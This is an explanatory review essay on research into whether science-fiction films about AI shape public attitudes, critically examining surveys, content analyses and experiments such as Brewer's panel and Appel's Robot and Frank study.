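Isabella Hermann argues in her 2021 article that taking screen AI literally distracts people from what governments and companies already do with real AI, such as scoring, nudging, watching and discriminating against people. She thinks the films themselves work well as metaphors. The Royal Society raises the same concern about distraction in its report and adds that present problems, such as bias and the loss of privacy, are harder to turn into a gripping story.

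Javorsky and Hermann would correct the public's view of AI in different ways. Javorsky's institute thinks powerful AI is a grave danger, but that a malicious robot is a bad picture of it. A film about a machine that does terrible damage without malice would suit her, but it would still draw attention away from the harms that concern Hermann.

Some people who hold this view think the films have influenced lawmakers too. In a foreword to *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), a report by students at SWPS University in Warsaw, Anna Mazgal of Wikimedia Europe wonders why Europeans are discussing bans on social scoring and predictive policing. She writes that the reason could be the evidence, or simply that enough members of the European Parliament have seen *RoboCop*.

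Mateo Sanguino (2025) tries to measure this influence in *The Pygmalion effect in AI* by comparing the dates of AI films, AI laws and 484,537 research publications. He uses a Granger test, which checks whether earlier values in one series help predict later values in another, and concludes that films significantly influence what the public thinks of AI. But films, publications and laws about AI have all multiplied over the same years. Series that grow together for a common reason, such as better computers, can pass this test even if none of them affects the others.

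The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on public perception of AI. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Their answers show that the Terminator comes easily to experts' minds too, but they are evidence about experts, not the public.

### Kirby on familiarity

David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, thinks that films can make people want a technology by showing it already working in a world where people need it and use it without fuss. He calls such a device a diegetic prototype, where "diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story. In *Minority Report* (2002), a detective sorts images in mid-air with his gloved hands. John Underkoffler, who designed the system for the film, later found backers to build a real one.

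A film with a dark plot can still promote a technology. In the horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), virtual reality turns a gentle gardener into a monster, yet Kirby counts it among the films that helped the technology along. Viewers can remember the technology without remembering the warning. Science fiction's influence on engineers is easy to document. According to *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, the makers of the Roomba vacuum cleaner named their company, iRobot, after Asimov's book, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, credits several novels about virtual worlds.

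Frightening stories may also prepare people for real dangers. Some veterans of the nuclear debate at the Royal Society's workshops thought public fear had been partly helpful because it made the industry's researchers attend to safety. Luke Goode argued in 2018 that stories about AI often distort the technology but are indispensable because they help people without technical training understand an abstract subject. Rojas used HAL in this way to make sense of the Hugging Face break-in.

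Familiarity is less useful when films show machines that viewers are unlikely to meet. People could actually put on gloves and goggles, but a lifetime of watching androids prepares viewers for an encounter that very few of them will have. Kirby's account, like Javorsky's, assumes that films change minds, so both are wrong about the public if audiences simply discount what they know to be fiction.

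### Kitzinger and the science-fiction alibi

The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger doubts that anyone has shown such an effect. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on how science fiction affects ideas about AI and robots, describes her 2010 work. She interviewed scientists and policymakers, studied documents and media coverage, and concluded that science fiction serves as an alibi. When people worry about a technology, its supporters blame the films and so avoid addressing the concern. The same supporters readily say that science fiction inspired them, treating it as confusing only for people who aren't scientists.

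Much everyday experience supports her. People have seen hundreds of films without believing the events in them, and fans of *Alien* don't suspect their colleagues of being androids. Someone who brings up Skynet may be using a famous name for a worry that came from the news, from work or from distrust of large companies. Genetically modified crops are a parallel. British newspapers borrowed from fiction when they called them "Frankenstein foods", but the Royal Society's workshop traced much of the hostility to concerns about corporate control, globalization and the legacy of colonialism.

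Green and Brock's experiments are the main difficulty for the view that viewers are protected by knowing a film is made up. Readers' beliefs moved by about as much whether the story was labelled "fact" or "fiction", so this knowledge may offer little protection. However, the story was about malls and psychiatric patients, which readers already knew existed, and they may be more guarded about androids. Viewers may also dismiss a film's plot but keep its assumptions. For example, a person can laugh at Skynet and still suppose that AI will be a single mind that becomes conscious one day. Pintér concludes from the research that the effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

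### What the films contain

Researchers can test the claim that films are skewed without questioning any viewers. The best-known map of the stories is the scheme of hopes and parallel fears that Cave and Dihal set out in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. It has four pairs. Control links the two sides of each, since people who lose control of the machine may get the fear in place of the hope. Films can show both sides at once, as these examples do:

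| Hope | Parallel fear | A film with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist moves his mind into a computer |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E* |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | *Her* |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* |

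The scheme shows the range of the stories but not how common each kind is, because Cave and Dihal deliberately paired every hope with a fear. The Royal Society's report, to which both contributed, goes further and finds that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West are either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of its workshops, found that control and its loss are recurring themes in films about AI.

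Even hopeful stories need conflict. Javorsky's institute helped set up a scriptwriting contest to encourage kinder portrayals of AI. According to Scientific American, the winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally until there is a murder.

Whether film AIs are mostly villains depends on the kind of story. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) reports that the AI is evil in stories about a threat, good in stories about liberation and ambivalent in stories about relationships. The first two results are nearly true by definition, so the relationship stories are more informative. In these, romances with an AI fail after a while, as do bonds between parent and child, but friendships can survive an early rejection if the human and the machine share a mission, as happens with Ripley and Bishop in *Aliens*.

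Pintér cites a 2024 book by Paula Murphy, who went through the main films decade by decade from the 1950s and found that AI characters changed from monstrous outsiders into complex beings capable of love, creativity and self-sacrifice.

Bieńko and colleagues recorded themes in 73 films and episodes. They noted the humanizing of machines, through a body or emotions, 113 times. Relations between people and machines came up 57 times, trust and distrust 42 times, and utopia and dystopia only 15 times. But the students drew some of their categories from the Royal Society's report, so their work doesn't independently confirm it.

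Mateo Sanguino counted words in the titles and synopses of 415 films. "Family" appeared 46 times, as often as "artificial intelligence", while "war" appeared 20 times. Many of these films seem to be as much about family as about conquest.

Films also give a skewed picture of the people who build AI. Cave, Dihal and two colleagues found 116 AI scientists in 142 influential films released between 1920 and 2020, and 92 per cent of the scientists were men. Men made up about 78 per cent of the real AI workforce at the time. This is one of the few cases where researchers have compared films with real-world data.

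*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) describes the skew in another way, distinguishing "strong" narratives, which give AI humanlike or superhuman faculties, from "weak" ones, which deal with existing systems that do particular jobs. Most science-fiction narratives are strong, but Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022), about a voice assistant and surveillance, and many episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* deal with weak AI. Journalists can tell strong stories too, as they did when covering Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient.

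Bory and colleagues counted no films, and the line they drew between weak and strong AI has since moved. In 2024 they classed every existing system as weak because each worked in a narrow domain. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, so a film about a machine that is good at almost everything has become less fanciful, but a film about a conscious machine is as speculative as it was.

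Together, the studies give stronger support to the claim that films portray AI as too human and too dramatic than to the claim that they portray it as a villain.

### Which films the researchers counted

All of these results depend on which works the researchers picked. *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026) covers only four famous films, *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*, and treats them as cultural texts without claiming to measure any effect on audiences. Other researchers take large lists from the film database IMDb and read only summaries. For example, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2024) analysed 565 pages of synopses with text-analysis software in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*.

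| Study | Works | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* | 300 | Fiction and non-fiction, so not only films |
| Cave and colleagues on AI scientists | 142 films | The most influential films with AI, out of more than 1,400 |
| Bieńko and colleagues | 51 films and 22 series episodes, 1927 to 2022 | Box-office and popularity rankings, with additions and removals by hand; Western works only |
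| Mateo Sanguino | 415 films | The IMDb keyword "artificial intelligence", if AI was central to the plot |
| Peiro and colleagues | 113 films | An IMDb search for films dealing with AI |
| *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* | 4 films | Hand-picked from different periods |
| *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* | 115 AI characters, 7 of them from films | Seven Japanese science-fiction experts |

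The films that scholars discuss most can differ from the films that most people see. *Ex Machina* appears in nearly every scholarly discussion of screen AI, but it took about $37 million at the box office. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, released the same year, took about $1.4 billion. In that film an AI wants to exterminate humanity and an android, Vision, helps to stop it, so most people who saw a film about AI that year probably saw a villain and a hero together.

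Of these samples, Bieńko and colleagues' comes closest to what people watch, because they began with the most profitable, most popular and best-rated science fiction. But they didn't try to make the sample representative, and they dropped some films for having little "cognitive value", which may have removed films that many people enjoy.

When a list of films is long, nobody may have watched all of them. Mateo Sanguino writes that the police in *Minority Report* use an AI system to predict crimes, but in the film the predictions come from three people with psychic powers. A synopsis also leaves out how a character comes across, such as the ordinary manner that hides that Ash in *Alien* is an android.

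Measuring how often filmgoers see AI requires a sample of films in general. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* takes this approach, using a trained model to search more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries for AI characters and for villains among them. But counting titles gives a forgotten thriller the same weight as *The Matrix*. None of these studies weighted portrayals by audience size, which the claim that films mislead the public requires.

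### Portrayals outside Hollywood

Two-thirds of the films on Mateo Sanguino's list come from North America, 23 per cent from Europe and 18 per cent from Asia, with some overlap. Most of what researchers say about films is therefore about Hollywood films.

Japan offers the clearest contrast. According to the Royal Society's report, the standard image of an intelligent machine there is Doraemon, a blue robot cat who travels back from the future to help a hapless schoolboy. He has starred in a new animated film almost every year since 1980. AI in Japanese fiction usually has a body, as in Western fiction, but it is more often a friend or a tool than a slave.

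The manga character Astro Boy, who first appeared in 1952, begins much like David in Spielberg's *A.I.* A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow. Astro Boy becomes a hero who protects people, although he has as good a reason for revenge as Frankenstein's creature.

This contrast rests on expert discussion and well-known examples. The closest thing to a count is in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, whose experts chose 55 characters from Japan and 52 from the United States. Coders rated each character's friendliness to humans from 0 to 1. Humanlike characters averaged 0.84, and AIs that run large networks averaged 0.82, although that group includes Skynet. Simple machines averaged 0.58, and helpers such as talking vehicles averaged 0.56.

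So the characters the experts chose were friendlier overall than the Terminator's fame would suggest. But 93 of the 115 come from novels, and the published averages combine the two countries, so they don't show that Japanese machines are kinder than American ones.

Japanese writers have also imagined dangers that Hollywood mostly ignored. In Shin'ichi Hoshi's 1970 book *Voice Net*, an AI spread through the telephone system offers people something like today's online recommendations. In Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, the android Lacia influences people through their reactions to her human shape and apparent sex. The threat she poses is persuasion, which is much closer to worries about chatbots than to the danger in *The Terminator*.

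Europe further complicates the argument, because the creator plot was European before it reached Hollywood. *Imagining AI*, a collection introduced by Cave and Dihal, has chapters on French, Italian and German traditions. In one, Eleonora Lima discusses Ranxerox, the android hero of an Italian cyberpunk comic, as a new kind of political subject.

Comparing Japan with the United States is a weak test of whether people who grew up with Doraemon are less afraid of AI than people who grew up with the Terminator, because the two countries differ in much else. American science fiction is also popular in Japan, so many people there will have grown up with both.

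## Surveys of people who watch science fiction

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing whole countries by comparing people within one country. They ask people what they watch and what they think of AI, then check whether the answers are correlated.

The quickest way to find out whether films have influenced people is to ask them, and most say yes. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 121 people in January and February 2023. All but eight said science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, and 16 said it had influenced them extremely. But Santos and colleagues recruited respondents from Reddit forums about science fiction and AI and then from their own contacts, and a third of the respondents held a doctorate. Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, surveyed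 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5 per cent named science-fiction films as a primary influence.

These figures show where people think their opinions came from. Someone may remember *The Terminator* more easily than the news report that changed her mind. Better surveys ask separately what people watch and what they think of AI, so respondents don't have to work out the connection themselves.

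### Viewers who find the films realistic

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) commissioned a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Quotas for age, education and gender roughly matched the census. Respondents ticked the things they thought AI could do from a list of ten. About half ticked "replace human jobs", 19 per cent "take over the world" and 7 per cent "feel emotion".

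Nader and colleagues first compared people by where they got their information about AI. About 560 respondents named entertainment and 572 named the news, with many naming both. The odds of a belief are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't. The odds of believing that AI could replace jobs were 1.39 times as high among people who named entertainment as among those who didn't. The corresponding figure for the news was 1.45, so entertainment had no special connection with the belief. Complaints about films usually concern the belief that AI could take over the world, and people who named entertainment were not significantly more or less likely to hold it.

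The stronger results came from comparing the 455 people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically with the 175 who thought it doesn't.

| Belief | Finds the portrayals realistic | Finds them unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
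| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

The percentages are calculated from the counts in Nader and colleagues' paper, and the first two rows leave out people with no firm view on the belief. Although the odds ratio is 4, the share of people who held the belief was less than three times as high in one group as in the other (42 per cent against 15 per cent).

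In a survey by Nader and colleagues, among people who find the portrayals of AI realistic, more than twice as many expected AI to replace jobs as thought it could take over the world. Nader and colleagues write in their abstract that this group was more likely to see AI as a partner or an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking jobs or spying on people, but that holds only in comparison with people who find the portrayals unrealistic.

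The result about taking over the world is also the least reliable in the table. Nader and colleagues give it a p-value of .005, which would mean that if the two groups held the same view, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one survey in 200. A standard chi-square test on the printed counts (108 of 455 people against 33 of 175) gives about .19, or roughly one in five. The published figure may come from a test that included the undecided respondents. Even if the gap is real, it is only about five percentage points.

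The gap in emotional relationships is much larger, but films may not have caused it. Viewers judge whether a film is realistic by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose two friends have seen the same films. One has read that some experts fear losing control of AI, and the other thinks computers only do what people tell them. The first calls *The Terminator* fairly realistic and ticks "take over the world", while the second does neither. A survey of a thousand such pairs would show a strong link between finding films realistic and fearing a takeover, even though both people in each pair had watched the same films. Similarly, someone already fond of a voice assistant has a reason to find *Her* believable.

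### Why fans may differ from everyone else

In March 2020 Paul Brewer and colleagues at the University of Delaware ran a national survey on AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the university's news site UDaily, 67 per cent of frequent science-fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, against 55 per cent of people who didn't watch the genre. Brewer found this fascinating because films often portray AI negatively.

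The same gap would appear if science fiction had no effect on people's views of AI and people who like technology watched more of it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 495 are technology enthusiasts. Whether or not they watch science fiction, 80 per cent of the enthusiasts and 40 per cent of the others favour developing AI. The only other difference is that 55 per cent of the enthusiasts are frequent viewers, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

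| | Frequent viewers | Non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 270, of whom 216 favour AI | 225, of whom 180 favour AI |
| Everyone else | 130, of whom 52 favour AI | 375, of whom 150 favour AI |
| Total | 268 of 400 favour AI (67%) | 330 of 600 favour AI (55%) |

A survey could find a gap in attitudes to AI between people who watch science fiction and people who don't, even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Researchers call this self-selection, because people decide for themselves whether to watch and therefore which group they are in.

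Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing viewers with non-viewers who are alike in other ways. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with the March 2020 data in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, controlling for age, gender, education, income, party, religion, reliance on technology and deference to scientists, among other things. Each step up in science-fiction viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

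This doesn't prove that films have no influence. If people who like technology choose science fiction and the films then make them slightly warier, the two tendencies could cancel out. Statistical adjustment can account only for what a survey measures, and nobody asked respondents whether they had loved gadgets as children.

### Asking the same people twice

A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can see how each person's answers change. In the imaginary population, enthusiasts support AI as much in September as they did in March, whether or not they watch science fiction. Viewers support AI more than non-viewers in both months, but neither group's support changes, so viewing predicts no change. If films were shifting opinion, heavy viewers' opinions should diverge from those of non-viewers who started with the same views.

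Brewer and colleagues used a panel survey, in which the research organisation NORC interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again between 21 September and 2 October. Both times, respondents said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. Brewer and colleagues reversed the answers on the ban and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 4. In March, respondents also said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked to people they knew about new technology.

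On its own, science-fiction viewing predicted almost no change in support. Each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 of a point, which is well within chance. But people who followed technology news nearly every day ended up 0.3 of a point more supportive than people who rarely did, after adjusting for initial support.

Watching science fiction was associated with different scores only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science-fiction viewers had a predicted score of 2.89 in the autumn, against 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who ignored technology news, the scores were 2.40 for keen viewers and 2.33 for non-viewers. However, science-fiction fans who regularly talked about technology had a predicted score of 1.77, almost a point lower than fans who never did.

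Brewer and colleagues think that mostly favourable news about AI at the time may have made frightening films look exaggerated to people who followed both. Of 114 news stories they examined from those months, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. They also suggest that menacing films may give people more to talk about than friendly ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't record which films people had seen or what they said to their friends.

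The two combinations also offset each other. The gap of more than half a point among followers of technology news applies to people who seldom talk about technology. For someone who follows the news and talks about technology nearly every day, the published coefficients imply that heavy viewing goes with about 0.2 of a point less support. Adding all the combinations to the model raised the share of differences in opinion it explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating them.

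A panel also misses the influence of films people saw long before it began. If a woman of fifty formed her picture of AI when she saw *The Terminator* as a teenager, its influence is already part of her answer in March. Controlling for that answer removes the influence that people who complain about the film are worried about. Six months is long enough to show whether current viewing is associated with changes in opinion over that period, but not to measure the effect of decades of films.

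The first interview included an open question about what came to mind first when respondents thought of AI, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Of the 1,936 respondents, only 35 named the Terminator or Skynet and ten named HAL or *2001*, while 554 mentioned robots. Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention a film, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned a film were also no more opposed to AI than people who didn't. Many of them could evidently picture a film's machine without basing their opinion of real ones on it.

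### A public that had barely used AI

Surveys taken before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 describe a public that had barely used AI. Nearly half of Americans told Brewer's interviewers they used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, but hardly anyone had held a long conversation with a machine or asked one to write a letter. According to UDaily, 27 per cent had heard a lot about AI, 59 per cent a little and 13 per cent nothing. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, fewer than half of respondents recognized that film and product recommendation systems use AI. *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence through Entertainment Media* (Baker, Scott and Toprac, 2021) contains the data from that survey, in a file dated 10 April 2020.

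People who have never used a technology have little except stories to judge it by, so films might have been more influential in 2020 than they are now. Or inexperience might have made people's opinions about AI so casual that their answers changed from month to month, which would hide any influence. Either way, surveys from 2020 don't show how films affect people who use a chatbot every week.

### Wanting a technology and expecting it

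Mind uploading and terraforming, which means altering a planet so that people can live on it, are still purely speculative, so people can't compare the films with their own experience. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults how strongly they supported developing each technology and how likely they thought people were to develop it. The first question measures an attitude and the second an expectation, which many surveys don't separate.

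People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. After controlling for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and overall viewing, each step up a four-point viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference between people who rarely watched the genre and people who watched it nearly every day was about 0.9 points, which is large for a survey of this kind. But viewing was not significantly associated overall with thinking that mind uploading was likely to happen.

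The survey also asked regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt when watching. The analysis split the total effect, meaning the whole difference associated with viewing, into a direct effect and an indirect effect through immersion. For support for terraforming, the total effect was 0.16 of a point per step and the indirect effect was 0.15, so immersion accounted for nearly all of it. For the expectation that mind uploading will happen, only the indirect effect was detectable, at 0.06 of a point on a scale from 0 to 3, and its margin of error reached almost to zero.

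One round of questions can't establish causation, even though the statistical term is "effect". People who find the idea of living on Mars exciting are likely to become more absorbed in stories about it. The survey also automatically gave an absorption score of zero to anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month, so a low score could mean that a person was bored by the films or simply hadn't watched many.

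Stories about mind uploading are often grim. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copies of people's minds as virtual servants, and in another, visitors electrocute an uploaded mind for entertainment. Fans still support the technology, which fits Kirby's argument that viewers can remember an invention and forget the warning. Self-selection could explain this equally well, since people who are keen on future technology have a reason to watch such stories. Science news was more strongly associated than science fiction with every answer. Each step up in how closely people followed science news was associated with about 0.4 of a point more support for either technology and 0.3 of a point more confidence that it would come.

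Newer surveys cover AI itself. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies cultivation theory to machines that could do almost any mental task a person can, and looks at news and entertainment as separate influences. In early 2025, the firm Centiment surveyed 601 Californians about AI in farming, without weighting the sample to match the state's population. People who watched more science fiction were slightly less likely to think that AI would benefit agriculture, by 0.11 of a point per step on a four-point scale.

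That is the reverse of what Brewer found among fans in 2020, but it was the only significant result for science fiction among eleven. Viewing had no significant association with beliefs about AI's effect on society, with support for using AI to manage crops, animals, water or supply chains, or with trust in any of five groups that might develop it. If a result has a one in a hundred chance of occurring by luck in a single test, it has about a one in ten chance of occurring at least once in eleven independent tests. The Californians' answers are therefore weak evidence that science fiction makes people gloomy about farming, and better evidence that it has little to do with most opinions about agricultural AI.

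### A review that found what it looked for

With so many small and conflicting results, a review of the whole literature would be useful. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) attempts one and concludes that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI". For this systematic review, the reviewers searched databases by set rules, began with 1,650 studies published between 2011 and 2023, and kept nine, although their text says eight in several places.

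Their search and selection of studies favoured their conclusion. They searched for phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes" and "consequences of negative stereotypes", which researchers who found no effect, or who studied friendly robots, would have had little reason to use. They also left Brewer and colleagues' panel out of the nine studies they selected, although it falls within their date range and measures both viewing and opinion.

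Several of the studies that Duan and colleagues included in their review contain no evidence about audiences. In one, Cave and Dihal sorted 300 works into hopes and fears. Another is a count of how 292 Chinese and American news articles presented AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. A third is David Gunkel's philosophical book about machines and ethics, although the reviewers' rules excluded books. The reviewers also conclude that young people are especially susceptible to negative portrayals, citing the AlphaGo paper and an article about teaching ethics with science fiction.

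Duan and colleagues summarized the studies in words and didn't pool their effect sizes. Pooling means converting each study's result to a common scale and averaging them, giving larger samples more weight. Without it, a reader can't tell whether "significantly" means a large or a tiny change in fear. Most of the nine studies have no results that could be pooled.

The clearest number in the review comes from Liang and Lee, who analysed a representative survey of about 1,500 Americans in 2017. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, but the correlation was only .06, so viewing accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the differences in fear between people (the correlation squared). Liang and Lee also found that about 26 per cent of respondents had a heightened fear of such machines. Duan and colleagues credit that figure to a 2011 article on the ethics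 of robotics, and so count one survey as two studies.

They also report the work of Nader and colleagues selectively. They include the finding that people who learned about AI from entertainment had higher odds of believing that it could take jobs or spy on people. They omit the findings that people who followed the news had similar or higher odds, and that entertainment made no significant difference to belief in an AI takeover.

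Duan and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They call the results mixed, rate most of the studies as medium quality and accept that personality and experience with AI may also matter. This is close to Pintér's view that the effect depends on context.

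## Experiments on what watching a film changes

Surveys can't easily show how a film affects its viewers, because the viewers chose to watch it. If an experimenter instead randomly assigns people to watch either a film about a robot or something else, the two groups should be similar on average, even in traits that no survey recorded, such as anxiety or a childhood love of gadgets. The film is then the most likely explanation for any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance.

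The result of such an experiment holds only for the film shown, the people who watched it and the day they answered questions. Small groups can also differ by chance, since three extra robot enthusiasts affect the result much more in a group of 28 than in a group of 1,000.

### Fifty-six students and a service robot

The experiment in *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, comes closest to an ordinary visit to the cinema. They recruited 65 people from introductory social science classes and randomly assigned each to one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists go to interview a man who is building a time machine.

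Both are science-fiction films set in the near future, 89 and 86 minutes long, and both were little known and had the same IMDb rating. Because the control film was also science fiction, a difference between the groups probably came from the robot, not from the genre or from watching a film for an hour and a half. Three people didn't finish the study and six had already seen or heard of one of the films, which left 56 people with an average age of 21. Of these, 29 had watched the robot film.

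Straight after the film, participants filled in a booklet about humanlike service robots that help elderly people, answering each question on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven questions measured how clear an idea they had of such robots, such as whether they could name several chores a robot might do. Seven more measured how well the robots fitted their view of themselves, such as whether using them was in line with their principles. The last seven measured willingness to use one, such as whether they could imagine doing so when they were old and needed care. About two weeks later, participants answered the same questions online.

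People who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of service robots, by 1.00 point, which is a large effect for a single film. The standard error was 0.23, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points.

The result also follows partly from the experiment's design. Someone who has just spent an hour and a half watching a robot keep house for an old man can easily name some chores, and a documentary might have worked as well. The booklet also didn't test whether the clearer idea was correct. The robot in the film holds a conversation, worries about Frank's diet and helps him plan burglaries because planning keeps his mind active, so a viewer could come away with a very clear picture of a machine that nobody could buy. The result is good evidence that a film can change people's ideas, but it doesn't show whether the film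 informed or misled them.

The film did not detectably make people more willing to use a robot. The total effect on willingness was 0.16 of a point with a standard error of 0.25. For a sample of this size, the exact multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.006, and the interval works out like this:

- 2.006 × 0.25 = 0.50
- lower end: 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.34
- upper end: 0.16 + 0.50 = 0.66

The film may therefore have made people less favorable by up to a third of a point or more favorable by up to two-thirds. The standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they varied from person to person, was 0.93, so the interval runs from a modest negative effect to a strong positive one. After two weeks the estimate was 0.12, with an equally wide interval.

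The experiment was too small to settle the matter. With a standard error of 0.25, a film would have to shift willingness by about 0.7 of a point for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect were 0.16, a study like this one would detect it about one time in ten. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 would take roughly 1,070 people instead of 56. Appel and colleagues accept that their sample was rather small and attribute this to the difficulty of recruiting people for a two-hour session and a second survey.

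### What the indirect effect leaves out

The abstract could easily give a different impression. It reports that people who watched the robot film understood the robots better, that this went with a stronger link between the robots and themselves, and that the link predicted more willingness to buy or use one. Appel and colleagues estimate this indirect effect at 0.30, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.70. The abstract doesn't mention that the total effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

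Researchers calculate an indirect effect by multiplying the estimates along the chain of intermediate steps. In this model the film could affect willingness by four routes, and the published estimates are enough to calculate the effect along each one.

| Route from the film to willingness | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer idea, then closer link to oneself | 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 | 0.97 × 0.39 × 0.84 = 0.32 |
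| Link to oneself, apart from any gain in clarity | −0.30 × 0.79 = −0.24 | −0.38 × 0.84 = −0.32 |
| Clearer idea alone | 1.00 × 0.07 = 0.07 | 0.97 × 0.11 = 0.11 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total effect, as published | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The rows add up to the totals to within 0.01, because of rounding. The first row is the indirect effect reported in the abstract. The second row is the film's estimated effect apart from the gain in clarity. This effect weakens the link between viewers and robots, cancelling most of the first row straight after the film and all of it two weeks later. The estimates behind the second row are too uncertain to show that the film put anyone off, but the same uncertainty applies to the total.

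Appel and colleagues reasonably explain this by suggesting that understanding a technology better can also make people dislike it. After the film, a student who had never thought about care robots may find it easier to picture one washing her father, and may not want that. If both happen, a company hoping to sell robots by showing the film would need to know the total effect, because the film would affect its customers through all four routes at once.

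Another weakness of the chain is that only its first step, who saw the robot film, was decided by chance. The later steps are correlations between answers in the same booklet about having a clear idea, feeling that robots suit one's principles, and being willing to use one. As in a survey, someone who was already keen on technology might score high on all three measures. The last link is the strongest, with a correlation of 0.82 between fitting one's self-image and being willing to use a robot, but the questions are very similar. A person who agrees that care robots are in line with her principles is quite likely to say that she could imagine using one.

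Methods researchers have found that a study can have more power to detect an indirect effect than a total effect of the same size. Appel and colleagues point this out, and they may be right that a bigger sample would have shown a positive total effect. For now, an indirect effect of 0.30 is compatible with a film that leaves people as willing to use a robot as they were before.

### Why a kind robot says little about Ash

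*Robot and Frank*, the film used in this experiment, is about a friendship, and its robot is plainly a machine that follows orders and betrays no one. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that stories in which a new technology is the dangerous result of human hubris might have worse effects. Their theory predicts more acceptance after any neutral or friendly portrayal but makes no firm prediction about frightening ones.

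If the large effect on clarity also holds for frightening films, a viewer of *Alien* might come away with a very clear idea of an android with secret orders. This is only a guess, and it is unclear what the viewer would do with the idea. The students were answering questions about care of the elderly, which few 21-year-olds have had to arrange. A film might have less influence on someone who has spent a year looking for a carer, or more if she was desperate for one.

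The experiment offers a small test of whether a story's influence depends on absorption. Viewers found the two films equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale), so a difference in absorption can't explain why the robot film made the idea of a service robot clearer. The experiment also found no sign that the film's effects depended on how absorbed a person was, but with so few viewers it could have detected only a very strong dependence.

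### Reading a story before meeting a robot

In an earlier experiment, which Appel and Martina Mara described in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), people met an actual robot called the Telenoid. It is the size of a large puppet, with a humanlike face and stumps for arms, and a remote human operator speaks through it and moves its head. Visitors often find it unsettling. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots better as they grow more humanlike, until a close but imperfect likeness makes people uneasy. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley.

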